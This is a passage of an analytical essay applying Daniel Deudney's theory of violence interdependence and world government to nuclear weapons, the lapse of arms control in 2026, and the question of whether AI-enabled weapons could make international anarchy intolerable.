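# Does advanced AI make anarchy between states intolerable?

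## When does anarchy between states become intolerable?

The world has about two hundred states and no government above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of a higher authority rather than disorder. Norway and Sweden have calm relations, but they still live in anarchy because neither could call a police force if the other attacked. By contrast, a citizen whose neighbour threatens her can appeal to courts and police that have authority over them both.

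Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that states can live safely in anarchy only while their capacity to destroy one another is limited, and that nuclear weapons ended this condition for the whole planet. Advanced AI may now be giving states and much smaller groups new ways to attack through computer networks, with weapons that choose their own targets, and with engineered diseases. Whether these also make anarchy intolerable depends on how much destructive capacity is too much, which is the subject of Deudney's theory.

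Deudney set the theory out most fully in *Bounding Power* (2007). In a review, Charles Kupchan (2007) ranked it among the most important recent books on international relations theory, and the International Studies Association later made it co-winner of a Book of the Decade award. But most of the field still treats world government, which Deudney thinks necessary in some form, as a fringe topic.

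### How much harm states can do each other

Most students first learn about anarchy between states through realism, the school that explains world politics as a struggle among states for survival and power. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, traces the realist picture to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", a war of all against all. On this view anarchy is always dangerous, and a dominant country, an alliance or a balance of power can bring calm only for a while.

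In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that anarchy is worse for individuals than for states. Individuals without a government lead wretched lives, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with helpers. Kings also have no one above them, and they face each other like gladiators, but their subjects go on working and trading behind the frontiers, so the same misery does not follow. The difference is that individuals can destroy one another more easily than states can.

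Deudney calls this quantity violence interdependence, the degree to which actors can do each other violent harm. In an interview, Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, he grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense. He complains that realists write about violence but leave out interdependence, while liberals write about interdependence, by which they mean trade, finance and institutions, but leave out violence.

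His central claim is that anarchy combined with intense violence interdependence is incompatible with security. Under weak or strong interdependence, anarchy is tolerable, if "nasty and brutish" at times, and states do not need a government over them. Without interdependence, the problem does not arise. The Inca Empire and Ming China could not reach each other, so a common government would have protected neither.

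In *Geopolitics as theory*, Deudney (2000) defines simple security as the absence of violence applied to bodies, which leaves out wealth, prestige and national independence. He argues that security in this sense has only two sources, scarcity of the means of violence and political arrangements that restrain their use. Much of the theory follows from this, because if the means of violence are no longer scarce, security depends entirely on political restraint.

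The scale could be circular. If someone defines "intense" interdependence as whatever level makes anarchy intolerable, the central claim is true by definition and cannot help judge a new weapon. To avoid this, one has to grade the interdependence from facts about weapons and terrain before asking whether states can live with it. Deudney points to the volume of violence, meaning how much destruction actors can inflict, and its velocity, meaning how fast it arrives. He does not attach numbers to either, so the boundary between "strong" and "intense" is a matter of judgement, and people who accept the whole theory could still disagree about where a particular weapon falls.

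### From the city to the planet

Geography and technology together determine the grade. Deudney calls their combination the "forces of destruction", adapting Karl Marx's phrase "forces of production". Marx held that the tools and resources of an age determine which economic arrangements can function. Deudney argues that weapons and terrain similarly determine which security arrangements can function, and he calls this theory historical security materialism.

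Terrain and technology together determine the degree of violence interdependence. People with warships can cross an ocean that would stop people with canoes. London and Moscow are as far apart as they were in 1700, but an attack that would have taken months to arrive then would later have taken hours by bomber, and would now take minutes by missile. Because technology changes and terrain mostly doesn't, the area across which people can quickly destroy one another has tended to grow. *Deudney* (2008), a set of chapter notes on the blog To Prove Nothing, quotes Deudney as saying that the space of intense violence interdependence "has expanded over time with far-reaching implications for security".

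*Bounding Power* follows its argument from the ancient Greek city to the "Global Village" of its subtitle. The inhabitants of a Greek city lived close enough to kill each other at any time, so they needed a government over the city but, by the same reasoning, not over the whole Mediterranean. Centuries later, James Madison and the other founders of the United States faced the same problem across a much larger territory. In Theory Talks, Deudney credits them with recombining older devices for restraining power so that a republic could cover that territory.

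Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, argues that the area that needs government last grew in the twentieth century, when intense interdependence spread across the whole Earth. He distinguishes a global era from a planetary one. The global era began when ships made the oceans a major transport route, and it culminated in the railway, the steamship, the telegraph, the submarine and the aeroplane. Nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and the use of Earth orbit opened the planetary era in the mid-twentieth century. He says the planet has become a locality, and that people should think about its politics as they once thought about a town's.

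In his 2000 article, Deudney presents the fit between material eras and political arrangements as a hypothesis, and his abstract ends with an agenda for further empirical research. The broad direction of this history is hard to dispute, since weapons plainly reach further and faster than they did. The claim that each increase in reach created a need for government over the larger area is contestable, and it depends mostly on the nuclear case.

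### Why a triangle

Hobbes concluded that if anarchy fails, the remedy is a ruler. Most realists keep his logic by treating government as hierarchical by definition, where hierarchy means order by subordination to one power, as in an empire or a centralised world state. With only these two concepts, every political arrangement falls somewhere between pure anarchy and pure hierarchy. States can then leave anarchy only by moving towards subordination to one power, and the only question is how far they should go.

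Deudney objects that a government can threaten its people as severely as the worst anarchy. If the concern is violence to people's bodies, it doesn't matter whether a foreign army or a domestic police force inflicts it, and Stalin's government killed millions of Soviet citizens while its authority was beyond challenge. In *Bounding Power*, as quoted in the chapter notes, Deudney calls the two extremes of anarchy and unchecked rule "fundamentally alike" because neither adequately restrains violence against the human body.

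A system halfway between anarchy and hierarchy is something like a decaying empire, whose centre can coerce some of its provinces some of the time. People there face the dangers of both anarchy and hierarchy. Each danger is smaller than it would be at the extreme, but may still be substantial.

Deudney adds a third possibility to anarchy and hierarchy, which he calls negarchy after the negative constraints that make it up. A negarchy is an order of mutual restraint in which members hold authority over one another through shared institutions and none rules the rest. Examples within a country include a court that can overrule a president and a legislature that controls the army's money. According to Theory Talks, Deudney defines negarchies as arrangements that negate hierarchy and anarchy simultaneously, and they can exist within a state or between states.

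An association of states could have binding rules, intrusive inspections and a powerful court, and so be far from anarchy, yet still have no ruler. A line from anarchy to hierarchy cannot represent such an association, because more authority on that line always means more subordination. On the triangle, the association moves along the side from anarchy to negarchy without getting any closer to hierarchy.

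Deudney calls these arrangements republican, though he concedes that the word already has too many connotations. He uses it for political associations that rest on popular sovereignty and mutual limitation. When the members are states, the association is a republican union, and his main historical example is the early United States.

A realist can answer that the third corner of the triangle does not really exist, because rules bind only if somebody enforces them, and anyone strong enough to enforce them on everybody is in effect a ruler. Constitutional republics are decent evidence against this argument in general, since officials in some of them have long obeyed courts that command no troops. They are much weaker evidence about rival states that keep their own armies. The triangle shows that leaving anarchy does not logically require accepting a ruler, but it is harder to say whether armed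 rivals could build the alternative.

### Modes of protection

People maintain anarchy, hierarchy or negarchy by continually managing force. For example, they raise armies, disarm rivals, sign treaties and open arsenals to inspectors. Deudney sorts these practices into two groups, which he calls modes of protection.

In the real-state mode, people seek security by concentrating, mobilising and using force. A ruler disarms everyone inside the territory and directs the army outwards. Deudney calls this way of building institutions "asymmetrical binding", meaning roughly that the strong party constrains the weak without constraining itself. When rulers across a continent do this, they produce hierarchy within each state and anarchy between states.

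In the federal-republican mode, people demobilise force, slow it down and spread control of it. They practise what Deudney calls co-binding, in which each member accepts limits on itself in return for the same limits on the others. These practices produce republics and unions of states.

Realists recommend concentrating force in all circumstances, but Deudney thinks this works only where violence is scarce and slow. In 1700, for example, two neighbouring kingdoms might each be able to raise an army of fifty thousand, and an invasion might take a season. A king who masses troops on the border can meet an invader there, and a larger army protects his subjects better. If a fortress falls, he has time to raise new regiments, find an ally or ask for terms. If he misreads his neighbour's manoeuvres and calls out the army for nothing, he has wasted money.

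Now suppose that each kingdom can destroy the other several times over in half an hour. The neighbour needs only a fraction of its arsenal to do this, so doubling the king's own arsenal leaves his subjects as exposed as before. If he keeps his weapons ready for instant use, his neighbour has reason to fear a sudden attack and to keep its own weapons ready too. Both sides then have minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and neither can undo a mistake. The habits that once protected people now add to the danger. Deudney argues in Theory Talks that the real-state mode is functional where violence is scarce and slow, but dysfunctional where it is abundant and fast.

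One objection to that reasoning is that the king's weapons may still protect his subjects by making the neighbour afraid to attack, even though they can no longer stop one who does. Proponents of this strategy, deterrence, say it keeps the real-state mode viable in the nuclear age.

Deudney expects federal-republican practices to fail where violence is scarce and slow, so he does not recommend disarmament for all times and places. A king who stood down his army in 1700 and relied on mutual inspection would have invited conquest. For the nuclear age, though, Deudney regards the federal-republican mode as necessary and sees it already at work in ordinary arms control. In 2016 he said the only question was whether arms control could go far enough and fast enough to avert catastrophe.

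### What "intolerable" means

Deudney calls an anarchy intolerable when it is incompatible with security. He doesn't mean that people will refuse to put up with it, and they may go on living in it for generations, as people do on flood plains. He starts from the need for security from violence and asks which practices and institutions would meet it in a given material setting. In Theory Talks he says that his arguments do not centre on explaining what has happened or what will happen.

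He does not always keep to this. In 2016 Deudney also said that, because violence interdependence is now intense worldwide, people should expect either a catastrophic war or the replacement of anarchy by some kind of world government with real authority. This is a forecast of a sort, but it rules out only a third outcome, in which anarchy continues indefinitely and nothing terrible happens.

The theory does not guarantee the better outcome. Deudney observes that states have usually formed when one group conquered the others in its area. Nuclear weapons make an exit from anarchy necessary because they make it easier for states to destroy one another. But they also make conquest harder, which obstructs the usual way out. Deudney used to expect that any use of nuclear weapons would shock governments into reform. By 2016 he was less confident, and thought it might instead lead to more arms racing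 and further use.

The judgement that an anarchy is intolerable is also less certain than the word suggests. Deudney himself says that nobody has good grounds for estimating how likely nuclear use is, or what would follow it, though people can establish roughly how much destruction states can inflict and how quickly. His claim is therefore hard to test, because we would expect a peaceful decade both in a safe anarchy and in a dangerous one where states had been lucky.

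### Is this technological determinism?

Technological determinism is the view that machines shape society and politics merely follows. A theory in which weapons determine how the world must organise itself looks like a clear example. Deudney anticipated this charge in the 2000 article, where he criticises the geopolitical writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as deterministic and reductionist, and offers his own version as a correction.

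His best available answer is that material conditions determine which arrangements can keep people secure, but politics determines which arrangements people adopt. Similarly, the weight of winter snow determines whether a flat roof will hold, yet builders in snowy places have still put up flat roofs. Politics may never produce an adequate response to what security requires.

Deudney thinks ideas play a real part in that interval. Nuclear explosions produced fallout before anyone understood it, and the physics did not change as people learned about it. Scientists began to study fallout seriously only after the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s, and parents then learned that radioactive material was collecting in their children's teeth. In Theory Talks, he credits the resulting public pressure with a key role in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and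 in space.

Deudney is not a strict determinist, since he also thinks people can decline a technology. In much of his later work he urges governments to forgo large-scale expansion into space, and in 2016 he compared making access to orbit cheaper with making uranium enrichment cheaper.

A subtler objection remains. Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist in international relations (constructivists hold that shared ideas largely make up political reality), said that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. If he is right, weapon counts and flight times don't show how insecure a state is, because that depends on which states are friends. Deudney replies that Wendt plays down material facts in *Social Theory of International Politics* but brings them back when he needs nuclear weapons and climate change to give humanity a common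 fate. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't answer the example. A better reply is that friendships can end faster than arsenals disappear, so a measure of what states could do to each other remains informative about the years when relations are bad and protection is most needed. But the example does show that the grade of violence interdependence describes how exposed states are to harm, not how likely that harm is.

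Separating what is needed from what happens also leaves Deudney without a strong account of how states would come to do what is needed. He expects any exit from anarchy to come through increasingly authoritative mutual restraints and a gradual standing-down of nuclear forces, but he leaves open why rivals would accept these measures.

### What counts as advanced AI

Advanced AI here means general-purpose systems that can plan and carry out long tasks through software tools with little supervision, and the more capable successors that companies are now building. The definition does not require a machine that outthinks humanity. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the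 most METR's current tasks can reliably measure. This figure reflects skill at mostly software work, and it matters for violence interdependence only so far as that skill turns into a capacity for harm. Deudney's own remarks on AI are scattered. In a 2016 interview, he said he had warned in *Whole Earth Security* (1983) that nuclear weapons and fast missiles would leave no time for human decisions and so make fully autonomous weapons attractive. He called these weapons D.E.A.D., for "destruction entrusted automatic devices". He mentioned artificial intelligence itself only in a list of major new technologies. Deudney's *Turbo Change* (2018) argues more generally that accelerating innovation is disrupting violence, the environment and information faster than institutions can adjust. His *Dark Skies* (2020) is about space, and Bleddyn Bowen's review presents it as following on from the argument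 of *Bounding Power* about nuclear weapons and world government. Deudney appears never to have graded AI on his own scale of violence interdependence, so doing so extends his theory and needs a separate argument.

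## Did nuclear weapons make anarchy intolerable?

Deudney finds intense violence interdependence across the whole planet only in the case of nuclear weapons, so they are the natural comparison for AI. They changed how much destruction states could inflict, how quickly and how far away, what it cost, and whether the victim could stop it. These changes happened over about fifteen years, and the bomb itself accounts for only some of them.

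### The bomb

On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. Air forces could therefore destroy a city before anyone had an atomic bomb. Five months later, a single aircraft dropped a bomb on Hiroshima that exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's study of the air war, estimated that doing the same damage with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 bombers. At first, then, the main effect of the atomic bomb was that a known kind of catastrophe required far fewer aircraft and crews.

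Hydrogen bombs were much more powerful. The largest American test, in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion. Later warheads are smaller because accurate missiles don't need such large yields, but the two main types on American submarines still yield about 90 and 455 kilotons, six and thirty times Hiroshima. The Cold War arsenals held the equivalent of several tonnes of TNT for every person on the planet, according to Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*.

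This destruction is cheap only for states that already have the means to produce it. The United States spent about two billion dollars, in 1940s dollars, on its first bombs, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The main obstacle is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Deudney notes that these materials emit detectable radiation and that the world's whole stock would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium. Once a state can build the bombs, destroying each additional city costs it little, and far less than the other side would have to spend to protect that city.

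In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie explained why it is so hard to defend against nuclear weapons. On their best day against Germany's flying bombs in 1944, London's defenders shot down 97 out of 101. The four that got through did limited damage, but if they had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered the defence a success. In ordinary air war, a defence that destroys a tenth of the attackers on every raid can win, because the attacker runs out of planes and crews. Against nuclear weapons, a defence has to stop nearly everything the first time. If one side launched 1,550 warheads, the limit in the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the other stopped 90 per cent of them, 155 would still explode.

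Scientists later found that an attacker might not survive even if nobody shot back. In the 1970s they found that the by-products of many nuclear explosions could thin the ozone layer, and in the 1980s that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Deudney considers these findings perhaps the most important recent addition to the case against nuclear weapons, and he estimates that a large war would cause anything from billions of deaths to human extinction. Researchers still dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the extinction end of that range is speculative. But the case doesn't depend on extinction, since a few hundred warheads on cities would end either superpower as a functioning society.

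### The missile

Germany's V-2 rocket reached London in about five minutes, and no defence could stop it. Each rocket carried about a ton of explosive, and V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain over seven months. The attacks never put Britain's survival as a state in doubt, because without a nuclear warhead the missile could not cause enough destruction to decide a war.

Nuclear weapons were also less dangerous before missiles could carry them. In the early 1950s, a bomber flying from the United States needed roughly ten hours or more to reach Moscow. Fighters could shoot down part of a fleet, crews could turn back if the order was a mistake, and leaders had hours to find out what was happening. An intercontinental missile covers the distance in about thirty minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take ten or fifteen. Nobody can recall either one after launch. By the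 time officers have confirmed an attack, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the warheads land.

Deudney treats speed and reach as separate revolutions from the one in destructive volume. He adds a revolution in information, because nuclear forces depend on satellites and computers to find and hit their targets. He exaggerates when he says that transport speeds rose by some four orders of magnitude between the railway and the ballistic missile. A fast train in 1900 travelled at about 100 kilometres an hour, and an intercontinental missile reaches about 25,000, which is 250 times as fast. But his main point stands, because missiles can get from anywhere on Earth to anywhere else within an hour.

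He also uses the distinction to argue that proposals to abolish ballistic missiles deserve more attention. What people call nuclear arms control has mostly limited missiles and bombers, so it has really been about the speed and reach of violence. Without ballistic missiles, states would still have nuclear weapons, but their leaders would have hours rather than minutes to think.

The distinction affects when anarchy became intolerable, if it did. Calls for world government were most popular between 1945 and about 1960, and for much of that time arsenals were small and slow to deliver. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, dates the nuclear revolution to the arrival of megaton weapons and intercontinental missiles. This later date fits Deudney's scale better. In 1950 the Soviet Union had a handful of bombs and no good way to deliver them to America, so the two countries could not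 yet destroy each other. By the late 1960s they could do so within an hour, and neither could prevent the other's attack. That mutual vulnerability is the benchmark for intense violence interdependence between states thousands of miles apart.

### Repair, reform and revolution

Deudney asks what political arrangements people need to stay secure and free in a world with nuclear weapons. He sorts the answers into repair, reform and revolution, by how much of the existing order each would change.

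Advocates of repair regard nuclear weapons as another military invention, and think states should deploy them, prepare to use them and look for countermeasures, as they did with tanks and aircraft. Craig describes a current version whose supporters hope that accurate missiles, better intelligence and missile defence could give the United States reliable superiority over every nuclear rival. Most of this school distrusts arms control, which the strategist Colin Gray thought states could get only when they did not need it. Repair is the answer hardest to reconcile with the arithmetic of defence, but Deudney believes it has had the most influence on what nuclear states do.

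Reformers accept that nobody can win a nuclear war and try to make sure nobody starts one. They rely on deterrence, especially second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after a first attack. If each side keeps submarines at sea that the other cannot find, an attack is suicidal and neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The argument fails if new technology, including AI, lets an attacker find the submarines.

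Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, called this situation the nuclear revolution. He argued that when both sides can retaliate, military superiority loses most of its value, because the side with more warheads is as exposed as the side with fewer. Leaders then have strong reasons to be cautious, and arms control can help by removing the weapons that most threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Deudney objects to the name because states keep their armies and anarchy continues, so he classes the position as a moderate reform.

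Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist of the late twentieth century, had more faith in deterrence than Jervis. In 1959 he thought that war would always accompany separate sovereign states, as E-International Relations notes, but two decades later he argued that more states should acquire nuclear weapons to keep the peace. In Craig's summary of the later view, deterrence is essentially a perfect defence and a world of nuclear-armed states would never see war. Waltz reasoned that even a foolish leader can see that he might lose his cities if he attacks a nuclear power. *Power, violence, and nuclear weapons* criticises him for using a supposedly apolitical theory to present a threat to humanity as a source of security. His two positions are also hard to reconcile. If anarchy means war is always possible, deterrence can make it much less likely, but Waltz gives no reason why the likelihood should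 fall to zero.

Revolutionaries hold that survival requires changing the world order, and Deudney calls their family of views nuclear one-worldism. *Nuclear Weapons and World Government (1987)* calls the basic version the Nuclear World Government Argument, which extends Hobbes's case for a sovereign from individuals to states with nuclear weapons. The Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, whom Cheneval quotes, wrote in 1947 that the bomb could save humanity either by blowing everything up or by forcing humanity to unite.

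John Herz, a German-born political scientist, developed a more material version in the 1950s. He argued that people give their loyalty to whatever can protect them. Gunpowder had shifted the role of protector from castles and walled towns to the territorial state, whose defended frontier formed a hard shell around its inhabitants. Bombers and missiles could pass over that frontier, so the state could no longer protect them. Deudney's own theory is close to this, and he echoes Herz when he compares states before the bomb to billiard balls and states after it to eggs. Histories of strategy tend to omit such critics or place them in the peace research of the later 1960s, but van Munster and Sylvest (2013) dispute that account.

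Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the early Cold War, came reluctantly to the idea of a world state. In 1947 he called it a potential "totalitarian monster". By 1960, with hydrogen bombs and missiles in service, he thought that only a world state with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons could remove the danger. But he never campaigned for one. According to Craig, Deudney attributes this partly to Morgenthau's fear of tyranny, but Craig argues that the historical record does not support that explanation. Craig thinks the real obstacle was the Cold War. Neither superpower would disarm unless it was certain the other had, and only a world government could provide that certainty. Yet neither would submit to a world government that the other might control.

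Deudney's one-worldism differs from the early kind in its remedy and its evidence. Nearly all the early writers wanted a world state, but they never found checks they trusted to stop it becoming a tyranny. Deudney wants a union in which no one, including the union itself, would have deployed nuclear weapons. His evidence includes discoveries made after the early writers' time, such as nuclear winter. He also worries that a cult or criminal gang might obtain a bomb, since threats of retaliation work badly against people with no territory to lose. And he thinks anarchy between states has damaged those that own nuclear weapons by making their governments more hierarchical, because the weapons have increased secrecy and given a single leader something like a monarch's power over life and death.

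### Eight decades without nuclear war

Many early one-worlders expected a nuclear war within years unless the world reorganised itself. It did not, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Quillette's May 2026 essay *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* gives the weapons much of the credit, arguing that fear of mutual destruction ended a series of ever larger wars. It also argues that abolishing the weapons would remove the constraint that prevents a third world war, and that such a war, fought without nuclear weapons, might kill more than 90 million people.

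Deudney's definition of security requires only the absence of violence. This supports the objection, because there has been no nuclear violence for eighty years. To answer it, he has to mean something closer to safety, which depends on what could happen as well as on what has happened.

The near misses give him some support. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. In 1995 Russian crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. The Quillette essay mentions both false alarms and concedes that nuclear weapons carry some risk of war as long as they exist. Newer evidence about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has persuaded Deudney that the superpowers came much closer to using nuclear weapons than people had thought, and that "dumb luck" was central to their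 avoiding it. Accidents could also have caused explosions. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded.

An optimist can read these incidents as evidence that the safeguards worked, since people checked the warnings, concluded they were false and did not launch. Whether that reading is right depends on whether each good outcome came from a safeguard that would work again or from something that could easily have gone differently. Petrov had no proof that the warning was false and trusted his own judgement over the computer's, so another officer might have passed the warning to his superiors. The 1995 alarm is weaker evidence of danger, since relations with Washington were good and the Russians could see within minutes that the rocket was heading away from them.

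Small risks also accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent every year and that each year is independent of the last. The chance of getting through a hundred years without one is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 0.61, which leaves a 39 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war. The table repeats this calculation for other rates. It also gives the chance of no nuclear war in the 77 years since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a war between two nuclear powers became possible.

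| Assumed chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 39% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The long peace is strong evidence against the last row, and anyone who put the risk at 5 per cent a year in 1949 should have changed their mind by now. But 77 peaceful years would be unsurprising at any of the lower rates, and those rates imply very different chances of war over the coming centuries. The objection therefore refutes the most alarmed one-worlders, but it doesn't show that anarchy is safe.

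Nobody knows the true annual probability of nuclear war, as Deudney told Theory Talks, and without it nobody can say whether deterrence has been worth the risk. Suppose a large nuclear war would kill a billion people. If the chance of one is 0.5 per cent a year, the average loss is five million lives a year, the same as if a conventional world war killed 90 million people every eighteen years. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the average loss is the same as from one such conventional war every ninety years, and a supporter of deterrence could reasonably accept that.

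The calculation also assumes that the risk never changes, and the one-worlders' case depends heavily on this. Craig writes that the combination of anarchy and arsenals portends an eventual nuclear war, on the standard definition of anarchy as a condition in which major war is possible. But war can remain possible every year without being inevitable, if the risk falls fast enough. If the annual risk started at 0.5 per cent and halved every decade, the total chance of nuclear war would stay just under 10 per cent however long anarchy lasted. Reform could be enough if reformers kept reducing the risk and never lost the gains. The reformers' dispute with Deudney is largely about whether states can do this without a common government.

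Nuclear weapons made violence interdependence intense, and this part of Deudney's argument rests on physical facts that few people contest. To call the resulting anarchy intolerable, one must also judge that states will not keep reducing the risk. That judgement is reasonable, but it is a political one that the size of the arsenals cannot settle. Some go further than Deudney. Lewis-Jones (2025), for example, describes the threat of nuclear war as an emergency that humanity is already in, in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*.

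### The blocked exit

Even if states need to leave anarchy, nuclear weapons obstruct the usual way out, which is conquest. The other traditional way was for several groups to unite against an outsider, but Deudney thinks a whole planet has no outsider.

Prussia shows how conquest worked before nuclear weapons. In 1866 it defeated Austria and its German allies in seven weeks and annexed the kingdom of Hanover, which had fought on the Austrian side. Five years later it led a united Germany. If Hanover had owned ten hidden nuclear missiles, Prussia's army could still have marched in, but Prussia might have lost Berlin and several other cities, so its leaders would almost certainly have left Hanover alone.

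A few warheads can wreck a country, which creates the need for a common government, but they can also deter a conqueror who might otherwise have imposed one. Deudney calls this effect paradoxically perverse. From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, a few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, proposed using war to force the world to unite while the Soviet Union was still weak.

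The American colonies united against a common enemy, Britain, but all of humanity could do the same only if people settled other worlds and came into conflict with them. Deudney points out that dangers like climate change, which threaten everyone, come mostly from the unintended effects of what everyone does, so they give states no common enemy.

Deterrence adds another obstacle. Craig argues that after the crises of the early 1960s, the superpowers found mutual vulnerability an easier way to avoid war than submitting to an authority they could not control. Leaders have less reason to replace deterrence the longer it seems to work, even if some risk remains every year. That leaves consent, which Deudney favours. But the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed within months.

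### Arms control at the end of 2026

Arms control has worked before. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says the declaration helped prepare the way for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a category of missiles, and for deep cuts to long-range weapons under START I in 1991. These treaties are probably the closest that armed rivals have come to Deudney's federal-republican mode, since each side destroyed weapons and admitted inspectors in return for the other doing the same.

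The last treaty in the series, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the two countries have no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty was already weak before it expired, because inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

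Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not accept. Trump wants a treaty that includes China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China refuses, saying its arsenal is still much smaller than America's or Russia's. Fakti (2026), citing Reuters, reported that American and Russian officials discussed a wider treaty in Geneva in late February. But according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), published in December, the United States was still not negotiating with either country.

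On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for eighty minutes in Shenzhen. They repeated the 1985 declaration and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and committed to no cuts. The Arms Control Association notes that the three countries, together with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

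Deudney blames the decline on states that abandoned arms control rather than on arms control itself. This is fair, since the treaties helped reduce arsenals while they lasted. But agreements that a government can suspend or allow to lapse leave anarchy in place, and the risk can rise again when relations worsen. His proposed union would also let members withdraw, so it would have to give them a stronger reason to stay than New START did.

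## What would AI have to change to have the same effect?

Nuclear weapons let states on different continents destroy each other within an hour, and neither side can stop the other. A weapon that uses AI could work quite differently and still have the same effect on anarchy, provided it left people as exposed. The nuclear case suggests six things to find out about any such weapon:

1. how many people it could kill or injure
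2. how fast the harm would arrive, compared with the time the victim needs to respond
3. how far away the attacker could be
4. how much an attack would cost
5. how many states, groups or individuals could carry one out
6. how much of the attack a defender could stop, and at what price

Only part of this list comes from Deudney. In Theory Talks he describes the nuclear age in terms of the abundance and velocity of its violence, and his history of the subject adds distance. Cost, the number of attackers and the state of the defence come from the history of the bomb, so the combined test is an inference from his theory.

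The harm has to be physical, because Deudney defines insecurity in terms of harm to people's bodies. A cyberattack that emptied every bank account in a country would not count in itself, but it would if people then starved. He attaches no numbers to his grades, but a reasonable benchmark for two rivals is that each could kill enough of the other's people to leave the survivors without a functioning state.

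To make anarchy intolerable, a weapon must both do great harm and be hard to defend against. These two factors matter most, and strength on the others cannot make up for weakness on either. The V-2 was fast and unstoppable, but it killed too few people to threaten Britain's survival. Distance then determines which states are exposed to each other, while cost and the number of possible attackers determine how many parties each state has to worry about.

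The speed of an attack matters relative to how quickly its victims can respond. A missile is fast because it arrives in thirty minutes and nobody can evacuate a city in that time. An attack that killed people over three weeks would also be fast if the victims needed three months to produce a remedy.

### AI as an input to weapons

A kilogram of enriched uranium can release as much energy as thousands of tons of TNT. An AI model is stored in a file with no destructive energy, so it can hurt people only through something else, such as a pump connected to a network, a drone carrying explosives, a virus, or a person who follows its instructions.

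When AI controls a physical weapon, the weapon still limits the harm. Better software can make a drone carrying one kilogram of explosive more likely to hit its target, but it can't make the explosion larger. Killing a hundred thousand people this way would take a great many drones, which somebody has to build, transport and launch. AI could help with all of this work, but the attacker would still need the factories and the explosives.

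It also follows that the right measure is uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than with the best alternative. Suppose that planning an attack on a power grid takes two hundred specialists, and that AI reduces this to ten. A large state could already hire two hundred, so AI would only make the attack cheaper for it. But the attack would become possible for a group that could never have hired more than ten. AI would then have greatly reduced the cost of an attack and increased the number of potential attackers, while barely changing the harm from each attack.

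An input can still be decisive when combined with a weapon that is already destructive enough. The ballistic missile added little to the energy of a hydrogen bomb, but it cut the time leaders had to decide from hours to minutes. AI may resemble the missile more than the bomb. If so, its greatest effect could be on existing nuclear forces. It might, for example, help one side find the other's submarines.

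AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that defenders can use it too, whereas enriched uranium does nothing to protect a city from a missile. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as broadly neutral between attack and defence, and point out that one system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They do think attackers often start with an advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Letting anyone download a model gives it to attackers as well as defenders, but restricting it leaves some defenders without it.

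So one has to apply the test separately to each possible use of AI, rather than grade AI as a whole. Governments will also find it harder to limit the number of attackers by guarding the ingredients, because a copied file, unlike plutonium, isn't scarce and doesn't emit radiation that inspectors can detect. But they can still watch the chips that run the file, and the laboratories and explosives an attacker would also need.

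Anyone who accepts Deudney's argument about nuclear weapons already thinks that anarchy between the great powers is intolerable, and for them AI can only make it worse. People who think deterrence has kept anarchy tolerable would change their answer if AI undermined deterrence, made conquest possible again, or gave destructive power comparable to nuclear weapons to people whom threats of retaliation don't deter.

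### Destroying and conquering

Violence interdependence measures how badly actors can hurt each other. People often confuse it with offence dominance, which is about whether attackers tend to win. Jervis says offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

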